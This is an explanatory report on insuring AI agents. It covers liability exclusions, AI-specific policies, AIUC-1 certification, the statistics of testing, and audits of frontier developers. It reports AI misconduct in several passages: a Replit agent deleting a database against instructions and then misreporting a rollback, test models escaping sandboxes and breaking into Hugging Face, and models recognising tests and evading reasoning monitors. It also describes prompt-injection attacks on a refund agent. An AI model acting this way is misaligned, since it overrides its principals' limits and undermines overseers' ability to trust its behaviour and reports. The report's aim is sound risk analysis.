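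Form CG 40 47 removes all three kinds of general liability cover (bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury) for harm "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to policies for products and completed work, and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI to include any machine-learning system that can produce "content or responses", and gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples.

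This definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was doing when the harm occurred. If an agent built on a language model opens the wrong valve and floods a basement, the exclusion probably applies, because the model can write text. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to Lyons's example of a vision system that passes a faulty production run, though a "pass" might count as a response.

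The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. A builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later injury on that project.

The Verisk forms matter less to most agent deployers than this breadth suggests, because general liability insurance never covered much of what agents do wrong. It usually doesn't cover losses from a wrong refund rule or a deleted database, for example. The exclusion from W. R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer, is a greater threat to deployers. Berkley wrote it for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies, and it removes coverage for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. According to Carrier Management (2026), it also applies to claims about a firm's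 failure to spot AI-made content from someone else and about the firm's internal AI policies.

A liability insurer usually has to pay for its policyholder's legal defense as soon as a plaintiff alleges something the policy covers, even if the allegation is false. Because Berkley's wording includes the word "alleged", an unfounded allegation that the firm used AI might end that duty. A well-advised plaintiff who hopes to collect from the insurer would therefore avoid mentioning AI, which would make AI claims even harder to count.

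Some other insurers have written careless definitions of AI. The Insurer's *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (2025) reports that Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence", and that Philadelphia Insurance defined generative AI as the content a generative AI tool produces, in a filing it later withdrew. American courts generally read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, so a bad definition may fail to exclude anything. As of July 2026, no leading court decision had interpreted the AI exclusions. That month, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

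### How far the exclusions had spread by late 2026

American insurers generally have to file new policy forms with state regulators, so filings give an early sign of changes in coverage. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. The records covered every state except Minnesota, and 2,369 were already in force. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, including Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway.

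These numbers overstate how many businesses have lost cover. An insurer that files one form in 30 states adds 30 records, and "in force" means only that the insurer may now attach the form to policies. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, told Carrier Management in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

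Sources also disagree about how readily regulators approve the forms. CSIS cites an April news report that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports that regulators approved just over 41% of filings made between January and late April and refused fewer than 1%. Many of the remaining filings were probably still waiting for a decision.

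About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a firm's main policy has run out. A firm can therefore have silent coverage in its main policy and none above it. If it has a $1 million main policy and a $5 million umbrella policy with an AI exclusion, and an AI system causes a $2 million loss that the main policy covers, the firm must pay $1 million itself.

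Cyber insurance has so far changed least. *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, from Big "I", finds sweeping AI exclusions in directors', professional, employment, fiduciary and crime policies, while cyber insurers indicate they will still pay AI-related claims.

### Whether exclusions help

Exclusions are useful because they remove a risk the insurer never charged for, and the customer learns before a loss that it isn't covered. Trout and colleagues see them as a healthy correction. Lam argues that an underwriter who can't exclude a new risk may refuse the customer, and most firms would rather lose cover for their agent than lose their whole policy. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects firms to want to buy the cover back, which would give insurers a reason to price it.

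But an insurer that excludes agents pays no claims for their accidents, so it collects no records on which to base a price. Trout and colleagues therefore call exclusions "a market exit, with no clear path to re-entry". Trades Coverage also found no state-licensed insurer that sells contractors a standalone policy to replace the excluded cover. By contrast, separate cyber policies were already on sale when general liability insurers began excluding cyber losses.

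Marsh, a large insurance broker, objects that AI is too mixed up with ordinary business to exclude cleanly from policies. Its chief executive, John Doyle, told investors in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", and that there had been very few claims so far. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, thinks it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they have a financial interest in making this argument, but the example of the builder with one AI-assisted estimate shows the problem is real.

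An exclusion's effect on safety depends mostly on whether the firm can pay for its own accidents. An excluded deployer with enough assets to pay for a $2 million loss would bear that loss itself, so it buys the payment control, which it would not have bought under silent coverage. For that firm, an exclusion improves safety more than cover at a flat premium does. The small builder with few assets still won't buy the control, and the people it harms can no longer collect from its insurer. A policy that names AI and charges a lower premium to firms that have the control would be better in both cases.

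### Policies that name AI

Affirmative coverage means that a policy explicitly covers AI losses. The simplest kind adds a few words to an existing policy. In June 2026 the specialist insurer CFC (2026) announced explicit AI wording for seven of its policies. Coverager's *CFC adds affirmative AI coverage across insurance portfolio* lists them as technology errors and omissions, professional liability, eHealth, intellectual property, management liability, media and cyber. The new wording addresses hallucinations (false output presented as fact), AI-generated content and model drift (a change in a model's performance over time).

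In July, CFC (2026) said that under its revised media policy, using AI to make content does not prevent payment for defamation or infringement claims. The change mainly removes doubt about cover the customer may already have had. It does not necessarily raise the limit or remove any other exclusion.

Other sellers have built products specifically for AI. The table draws mainly on CSIS's survey of the market.

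| Seller | What it covers | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A system's measured performance falling below an agreed level | Buyer and insurer must first agree on a measure, such as an error rate |
| Armilla | Underperformance, hallucinations, inaccuracies and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million, backed by the Lloyd's syndicates Chaucer and Axis |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI | For medium and large deployers; claim must arrive during the policy period |
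| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million; depends on an audit |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, and violations of the EU's AI Act | Added to a cyber policy; only for firms with their own generative models |

These products cover different events. A policy that pays only for lawsuits would not have helped Lemkin, who never sued. aiSure suits a tool that makes thousands of similar decisions, such as a mortgage-screening system that Munich Re evaluated and insured. But an agent could stay above its agreed accuracy all year and still delete an important database. AXA XL's endorsement excludes firms that use someone else's model, as most deployers do. AIUC's customers include the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover for infringement and reputational damage caused by AI-generated content.

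Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times the limits on offer, and they describe the products as expensive and often narrow. Frontier developers face a similar shortage. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks.

Demand for AI cover looks weaker once price is considered. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. For a firm paying a $50,000 premium, 10% is $5,000. A deployer with the payment control has expected losses of $40,000 a year, so its insurer would need a much larger increase.

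### Defining an agent and its intentions

The Verisk definition treats a chatbot and an agent alike. Trout and colleagues find this workable for an exclusion, but suggest that policies meant to cover AI should distinguish systems that return an answer and wait from systems that carry out plans. The distinction helps with pricing, because a chatbot can't send a payment. An insurer could define an agent as software that uses a machine-learning model to choose and carry out actions in other systems. The insurer should also specify whether the policy still pays if an employee approved the harmful action.

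A narrow definition can leave a gap between two policies. Suppose a firm's professional liability policy excludes all generative AI, and the firm buys a new policy that covers only agents. If its customer-service chatbot invents a refund rule, the older policy excludes the resulting claim, and the new one doesn't cover it because the chatbot took no action. The safest approach is to use the exclusion's definition of AI in the new policy.

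Adding AI wording to a policy can make its existing cover less certain. National Law Review's *Defining Artificial Intelligence for Cyber and Data Privacy Insurance* (2025) raises the question of whether AI wording in a coverage grant changes what the policy covers. If one clause expressly covers AI-related data breaches, an insurer might argue that the other clauses do not cover AI-related losses. Stating in the policy that the new wording does not narrow any existing cover should prevent this.

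Acts that look deliberate are harder to deal with, because liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze, against instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. An insurer could argue that a planned intrusion is not an accident. The policyholder has the better argument, because the exclusion concerns its own intentions and nobody at the company intended the break-in. But it may need an expensive lawsuit to establish that.

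CSIS describes advice to corporate security chiefs to check how their cyber policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. It might pay for harm by an intruder or a dishonest employee but not by an agent with a valid password, because the agent could count as neither.

One solution is to treat any harmful act outside the agent's instructions as accidental, unless a senior manager ordered it or knew about it and let it continue. The last condition limits moral hazard. If a company sees its agent ignore a freeze in January and keeps it running, the company should not be able to claim for a loss the agent causes the same way in March.

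### Failures of the underlying model

Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of an agent's underlying model, including hallucinations, outages and systemic defects. They reason that one defect could hit thousands of policyholders at once. They accept that without good logs it is often impossible to tell such a failure from a deployer's mistake.

Even with perfect logs, this exclusion could remove most of the policy's coverage, because many of an agent's errors begin with the model producing a wrong output. If every hallucination counts as an upstream failure, the policy would cover little more than bad configuration. The deployer can't recover much from the developer either, because of the liability caps described earlier. With a $2 million loss and a $60,000 cap, the deployer would pay the other $1.94 million itself.

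An insurer could narrow the exclusion to cases where the same defect or outage has harmed a stated number of the provider's customers, and keep covering errors that affect one policyholder. Or it could cover all model failures up to a lower limit, say $500,000 per policyholder. If a thousand policyholders had losses at once, the insurer would owe at most $500 million instead of $2 billion. A buyer comparing policies should ask each seller whether the policy covers an ordinary hallucination that isn't part of a wider outage or defect.

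### Counting a thousand errors as one loss or many

Software repeats its mistakes, so how a policy groups related losses can matter more than the size of its limit. Suppose the firm pays the first $25,000 of each loss (the deductible), and the insurer then pays up to $1 million per loss and $5 million per year.

| What the agent does | Total harm | Insurer pays if it is one loss | Insurer pays if each error is a loss |
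|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1,000 customers a wrong refund rule, costing $2,000 each | $2 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Puts the same bad clause in 10 contracts, costing $300,000 each | $3 million | $1 million | $2.75 million |
| Misprices 1,000 orders, costing $40,000 each | $40 million | $1 million | $5 million |

Each refund error is smaller than the deductible, so the firm collects nothing unless it can group them. With the contracts, the firm wants ten separate losses, because each then has its own $1 million limit and the insurer pays $275,000 on each. For 1,000 equal errors under this policy, the firm collects more by counting them separately if each error costs over $26,000. Neither side can know before an accident which rule it will prefer, so they should agree on one when they sign the policy.

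Many policies count "related, repeated or continuing acts" as one event, but the phrase is open to dispute. Trout and colleagues point out that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts have often looked at whether losses were close together in time and place, but an agent can make the same mistake in Vancouver in March and in Toronto in August. Grouping all losses with a common cause is too broad, because almost all of an agent's errors come from the same model, and an insurer could try to fit a year of unrelated mistakes under one $1 million limit.

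Trout and colleagues suggest that the policy name the unifying factor, for example by stating whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss. A clause for agents could group errors that come from the same fault in the same version of the agent, whether in its instructions, data or tools.

Grouping can also change which year's policy pays. Under a claims-made policy, which covers claims that arrive during the policy period, insurers often treat all related claims as if they arrived when the first one did. If one customer makes a claim in December and 999 others make related claims in January, all thousand may count as December claims. A firm that bought its first AI policy on 1 January would then have no cover for any of them.

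The counting rule can give the firm a reason to stop an error quickly. Suppose the refund agent misleads 600 customers before the firm finds the fault and 400 more before anyone switches the agent off. If the policy groups only the errors made before discovery, the insurer pays its $1 million limit toward the first $1.2 million of harm. Each later error falls below the deductible, so the firm bears the $800,000 of harm caused by its delay. With the $300,000 contracts, the same rule would give each later error a fresh limit, which would reward delay. A policy covering both kinds of error should instead exclude errors made more than a set time, perhaps 24 hours, after the firm learns of the fault.

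## Testing and certifying an agent

An insurer that cuts the premium for a payment control has to know that the control exists and works. Few insurers can send engineers to every applicant, so many will rely on a certificate and the test results that support it. AIUC launched its certificate for agents, AIUC-1, in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC-1 draws on frameworks including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's AI Act, and adds safeguards that an auditor can check.

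AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* by Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, an accredited AIUC-1 auditor. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the firm's safeguards and help close them. AIUC then runs technical tests on the agent, an outside auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests every quarter and a full audit every year.

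Suppose an airline wants to certify a refund agent that handles a million conversations a year. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their bookings and pays refunds.

### Fixing the scope

The airline first has to write down exactly what the certificate will cover. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. According to the response, this description should include the model and its version, the agent's instructions, its data sources, tools and permissions, any other agents it can call, and the points where a person has to approve an action. For the refund agent, the scope might specify one model version, the fare rules in force on 1 June, access to bookings but not card numbers, and refunds of up to $500.

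These details matter as much as the model does. If the airline raises the limit to $50,000, the same mistake can cost 100 times as much. Trout and colleagues compare a certified agent that trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Even if both had the same model and safeguards, the likely claims would be very different.

Writing down the scope can also expose a bad design before testing. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", which says that an agent should do at most two of three risky things: read material from outsiders, access private data, and send messages out or make important changes. The refund agent does all three, so a customer could hide an instruction in an attachment that gets the agent to pay out money or reveal someone else's booking. The airline could fix this by having a person release each payment and by checking outgoing messages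 for private data.

The firm seeking a certificate chooses what it covers. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. A vendor with ten agents could certify only its safest and put the badge on its home page. Sigman says that firms typically start with their riskiest agents, but a buyer should still check that the model version, tools and data in the audit report match those of the agent it is about to use.

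### Checking the firm's controls

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six domains. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article for ElevenLabs, Limebear reports that these break down into 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. Which requirements apply depends on what the agent can do.

| Domain | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another |
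| Security | 10 | Detect hidden instructions; block unauthorised actions |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent false statements and unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name who approves changes; keep logs; plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

Only six of the 51 requirements call for outside technical testing. For most of the others, the auditor looks at policies, settings and records. The certifier BSI describes its part of the work in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as an audit of "governance, policies, processes and operational controls". Such an audit can show that the $500 limit is in the software and that a named manager approved the last change of model, but not how the agent will answer a customer whose case the fare rules don't mention.

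An insurer might care most about some of the optional controls. Human approval for sensitive actions, which the $30,000 payment control provides, is a supplemental control in AIUC-1, while limits on the number and size of transactions are among the main controls. A firm could therefore earn the certificate without the control for which its insurer offers a discount, so the insurer has to read the audit report to see which controls the firm chose.

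A firm can meet the two requirements on society mainly by supplying the model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is sensible for an airline, which cannot test whether a model can help make a nerve agent. But the auditor then confirms only that the developer's results exist, without repeating the tests.

For audit records, AIUC advises relying on logs of what the agent read, which tools it used and what happened next, and treating the model's own account of its reasoning as unverified. Agents can make false statements about their work, as the Replit agent did when it told Lemkin about the rollback.

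### Measuring how often the agent fails

Technical tests include benchmarks and performance evaluations. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, which makes the scores easy to compare, but the scores reveal little about how well an agent will handle one airline's refunds. A performance evaluation measures how often a particular agent fails under the conditions it will meet in use. For example, the airline's testers could give the agent a random sample of past customer questions and have staff check each answer against the fare rules.

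Suppose the agent answers 5,000 such questions without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^5000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.06%, so the test rules out any higher failure rate at 95% confidence. But at that rate, an agent that handles a million conversations a year would still fail 600 times. At $2,000 each, as in the example of the wrong refund rule, those failures would cost $1.2 million.

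The highest failure rate that a clean run leaves open is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than these figures, or even zero. A few failures make little difference. With five failures in 5,000 tests, the best estimate is 0.1% and the upper limit is about 0.2%.

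A few thousand tests are therefore enough to measure common, cheap mistakes, such as wrong answers about refunds, but far too few to measure rare, expensive ones. The deployer in the earlier example had a 5% chance each year of a $2 million loss. If its agent makes 100,000 payments a year, that is about one disastrous payment in two million, and ruling out a higher rate would take about six million tests without a failure.

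Testing the payment control directly is much easier. Testers can order the agent to make a thousand payments above the limit and count how many go through. If ordinary software outside the model enforces the limit, it should treat every payment the same, and a modest number of tests will show whether it works. The people who approve payments should be tested too, because someone who sees 200 requests a day may approve them all. The deployer can add some obviously bad payments to the queue and see how many its staff reject.

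### Attacking the agent

In red teaming, testers try to make the agent fail. One tester might claim to be the airline's chief executive and order a refund, while another hides the same instruction in an attached document, which is called prompt injection. AIUC-1 requires outside testers to check at least every three months whether they can get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions outside its scope. Trout and colleagues also recommend testing with long conversations, because an agent that refuses the first request may comply by the tenth.

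A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and gives some idea of how much damage it could do. If a tester tricks the agent into paying a $500 refund, the next step is to check whether the same trick works a thousand times in an hour. A failed attack proves much less, because the testers may have lacked the skill, time or access to find a weakness.

The 0.06% figure assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the agent will meet, so it does not apply to a test of 5,000 attacks, the kind of count companies like to announce. Most customers are not attacking the airline, so an agent's failure rate under attack could be far higher than its rate in ordinary use. It could also be lower, because an agent may resist every known form of prompt injection and still misread the rule on bereavement fares.

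The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and use software to produce many versions of each. If 5,000 tests consist of 50 scenarios in 100 wordings each, and the agent passes or fails all the versions of a scenario together, the airline learns about as much as it would from 50 tests. Even if the agent passed every test, its failure rate could still be about 6%.

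Even a perfect sample of last year's attacks would not give a reliable failure rate for next year, because when one attacker finds a trick that works, others can copy it. An agent with no failures may have thousands within days. The number of attacks in a test therefore mostly measures the testers' effort. A buyer learns more from which kinds of attack the testers tried, how long they kept trying, and what happened when they succeeded.

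### Injecting faults

Some products consist of several agents that pass work to one another. In the airline's case, one agent might find the fare rule, a second calculate the refund and a third pay it. Each could pass its own tests, and the system could still fail if the third agent accepts everything the first one sends without checking it.

Trout and colleagues recommend chaos testing for such systems, a practice that Netflix, Amazon and Google developed for large computer networks. The testers break one part and watch the rest. They might change the time limit for claims from 90 days to 900 and see whether the second agent notices, the payment limit holds, and anyone receives an alert. They could also delete the file of fare rules to see whether the agent says it can't find them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests these models more often failed to mention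 such obstacles than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did, although they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

A chaos test shows how the system handles the faults the testers thought of. It can't include other companies' agents, which the airline doesn't control and may not know about. None of AIUC-1's 51 requirements specifies fault injection by name, so an insurer covering a system of several agents should ask for it separately.

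### Repairing the agent and testing it again

When the tests find a fault, the firm fixes it and the testers try again. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, did this with OpenAI in autumn 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. An early variant, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. The variants with the full safeguards for public release had refused them throughout.

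The assessment took 18 days from first access to final report, so repair and retest can be quick. A certificate has to record the exact configuration, because a reader who knew only the model's name could not tell which of these results applied to their own product.

Passing the same test after a repair is weaker evidence than passing it the first time. A firm that has seen the 50 scenarios can add a rule for each one its agent failed, as a student can memorise the answers to an old exam. The testers should keep some scenarios secret and write new ones for every round. Before accepting a clean result, a buyer should ask how many failures there were in the first round and whether the final tests were new.

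### Changes after the certificate

Most agents run on models that change often. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September; *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two other models, on 7 October; an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October; and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. All four came out within 11 weeks, less than the interval between AIUC-1's quarterly tests.

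AIUC-1 deals with such changes mainly through the firm's own procedures. The firm must decide which changes need approval, name the person responsible, test the new version internally and keep a record. A new model is on the list of changes that need approval. But if the airline switches models the day after a quarterly test, the agent could handle about 250,000 conversations before an outsider tests it again.

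For other changes, the standard gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of one that needs approval. This is a loose threshold for a good agent. If accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, the score changes by about 1%, but the agent makes twice as many mistakes. A firm would do better to base the threshold on the failure rate.

AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that a change to the model, tools, permissions or spending limits should trigger a reassessment of whatever it affects. An insurer could list the same changes in the policy and require the firm to report them within a few days. Requiring a full audit each time would be a mistake, because firms would delay security updates to avoid the cost.

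The standard also changes. *AIUC-1*, an unofficial guide at ai-era.pages.dev, reports that the update for the first quarter of 2026 modified 26 requirements. Two agents with the same badge may therefore have met different versions of the standard.

### The ElevenLabs certificate

ElevenLabs (2026) announced on 11 February that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Its agents had gone through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, the policy covers data leakage and financial loss from hallucinations, and traditional insurers back it. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* adds that the policy also covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers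 deploy.

This was an improvement on a questionnaire, because somebody tested the product and an insurer agreed to take on some of the risk. But there is little public evidence. ElevenLabs wrote that the tests confirmed its agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment" but did not give the number of failures, the name of an insurer or the limit of the policy. If the tests were spread evenly, there were about 417 in each category. Even if the agents passed every test, and the tests were independent and representative, that would not rule out a failure rate of 0.7% in any single category.

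The scope of the tests is a bigger problem. ElevenLabs says that its platform runs more than three million voice agents, so there was about one test for every 500 agents. Customers give these agents their own instructions, data and tools, so the tests can support claims about the safeguards all the agents share but can't establish that a particular clinic has connected its agent to the right appointment book. AIUC likewise advises financial regulators that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has set up the system properly.

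Customers can get a certificate for their own agents, and ElevenLabs says its platform takes them "up to 75%" of the way. Limebear reports that the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified an agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. Reusing the evidence for shared safeguards saves work, but the remaining quarter deserves most of an insurer's attention because it probably includes much of what makes one customer's agent riskier than another's.

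### One control under four frameworks

A buyer may also find certificates and frameworks that were not written for agents. The differences are easiest to see with a single risk, such as a refund agent giving customers a false rule.

Under AIUC-1, the airline needs safeguards against false statements and a plan for dealing with customers who lose money because of them. Outside experts must also test for false statements at least every three months. This testing is mandatory for agents that produce text or speech, according to *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, myctrl.tools' copy of the standard. As worded, the requirement sets no maximum failure rate, so the certificate shows that the tests took place, but a buyer has to look in the report for the rate.

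ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Under it, the airline would have to assess the risk of false statements, make someone responsible for that risk, and choose its own test and pass mark for checking the system. An outside body certifies the management system for three years and visits every year. Accreditors can check these certification bodies against the requirements in ISO/IEC (2025). Three national bodies have accredited BSI for its ISO/IEC 42001 work, whereas AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1.

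NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. The framework advises organisations to measure whether their systems are valid and reliable. A companion document on generative AI lists "confabulation", meaning confident false statements, among the risks.

STAR for AI is a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. At the first level, a firm publishes its own answers to a long questionnaire about its controls. A higher level adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A buyer can read how an airline, for example, says it checks its agent's answers and compare that with other firms' entries, but the registry does not require an outsider to question the agent.

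| Framework | What the airline does about false statements | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Adds safeguards, has the agent tested every quarter, plans for losses | AIUC and an auditor it has accredited | Certificate for a particular agent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assesses the risk and chooses its own tests | A certification body | Certificate for the management system |
| NIST AI RMF | Follows as much of the guidance as it chooses | Nobody, unless the airline hires someone | No certificate |
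| STAR for AI | Answers questions about its controls | The airline; at a higher level, also a certification body | Entry in a public registry |

The Air Canada case shows why an auditor needs to compare an agent's answers with the sources it cites. AIUC-1 gives citations as an example of a safeguard against false statements, but Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rule while stating the opposite. An auditor who checked only that the chatbot gave its sources would have passed it.

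The frameworks can complement one another, because a good management system makes the airline more likely to notice a bad test result and act on it. But only AIUC-1 requires an outsider to measure how often this particular agent misleads customers, which an insurer may want to know.

### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, an assumption that has become harder to defend. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding from November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

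Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but breaks a rule in 0.3% of the cases it takes to be real. In 5,000 tests it will break the rule about three times, so the measured rate will be 0.06%. In use, where it takes every case to be real, the rate will be 0.3%, five times as high. If the agent passes all 5,000 tests, only the 1,000 it did not recognise count as evidence, and they do not rule out a failure rate of 0.3%.

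Very good results are hard to interpret because nobody knows the real percentages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This may well be a large improvement, but six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider it together with the evidence that the model recognises tests.

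METR (2026), an outside evaluator that examined GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because the models could have learned to evade detection. In METR's view, tests before release cannot settle whether this has happened, and an evaluator needs deep access to the developer's internal systems. A deployer's auditor will rarely have such access.

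Recognizing a test matters most when a model is able to follow a rule but might not, for example when a restriction keeps it from finishing a task. It matters less when the model lacks information. If a model has no information about an airline's refund rule, detecting signs of a test won't supply the rule, although the model may answer more carefully. A spending limit in separate software works whether or not the model treats the payment as real, which is another reason to put important controls outside the model.

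Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise by using the agent's real tools and copies of real customer requests. Sigman writes that AIUC runs its tests on the system in production, which should help, although the agent may still recognise an obvious attack. OpenAI has tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating its staff's use of its coding agent, Codex. The airline could do something similar and compare the agent's failure rate in tests with the rate in a random sample of real conversations. A much higher rate in real use would mean the tests are missing failures, whatever the cause.

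### Whether certified agents cause fewer losses

Neither ElevenLabs' announcement nor AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board cites a study showing that certified agents cause fewer losses. A good study probably doesn't exist yet, since the first policy based on AIUC-1 dates from February 2026 and liability claims can take years.

Such a study would also need many firms. Suppose certification cuts a firm's yearly chance of a large loss from 5% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, researchers would need about 600 certified firms and 600 similar uncertified firms. Similar uncertified firms would be harder to find, because careful firms are probably more likely to seek certification, and they would have had fewer losses even without it.

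The case for certification so far rests on analogy. Trout and colleagues point to devices that cut off the current when a damaged wire sparks. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body founded by insurers, published a standard for them in 1996, and the American electrical code required them from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The fall is encouraging, but the figures don't compare homes that had the devices with similar homes that lacked them. The law also made the devices compulsory, while AIUC-1 is voluntary.

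Insurers could produce better evidence if they planned for it now. They would have to test some uncertified policyholders too, keep everyone's results from before any repairs, and later match those results with claims. An insurer that can't test every applicant thoroughly could choose by lottery who gets the full tests and help with repairs this year and who has to wait. The two groups would then be alike at the start, so lower losses in the tested group would be good evidence that the tests and repairs themselves prevent harm.

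## Auditing the company that builds frontier models

An airline can limit what its refund agent may do and have it tested every quarter, but it can't inspect the company that trained the underlying model. Some serious risks arise inside such companies, often before any customer has access to the model. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI later described how autonomous agents had coordinated during the incident. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and into other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report.

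No deployer was using OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face break-in, so no deployer's certificate or payment limit could have helped. An outsider could have found the weakness beforehand only by examining how OpenAI isolated its tests and who approved them.

### Risks that an agent's certificate misses

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the developer as a whole, based on deep access to its unpublished information. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, the auditing institute. His co-authors include Trout and Dattani of AIUC and staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations that could get more work if developers adopted the plan.

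The paper warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly judges one part of a company but wrongly applies the result to the whole. Internal use of models is one source of these errors. A developer has many models besides its public product, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor could find the public product well controlled and never learn that engineers use a riskier model every day.

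Another is the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. A company can protect its public service and still leave the servers that store the weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen. If a thief stole the weights of the model behind the airline's refund agent, the agent would still pass every test in its certificate, but the thief could use an unfiltered copy to attack other companies.

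Auditing a finished agent also doesn't show how its developer makes safety decisions. Suppose a developer's testers ask for two more weeks of testing and a manager refuses because a rival is about to release a model. The new model may handle refunds perfectly, so the airline's auditor finds nothing wrong. But the same manager may refuse again when the next model is more dangerous.

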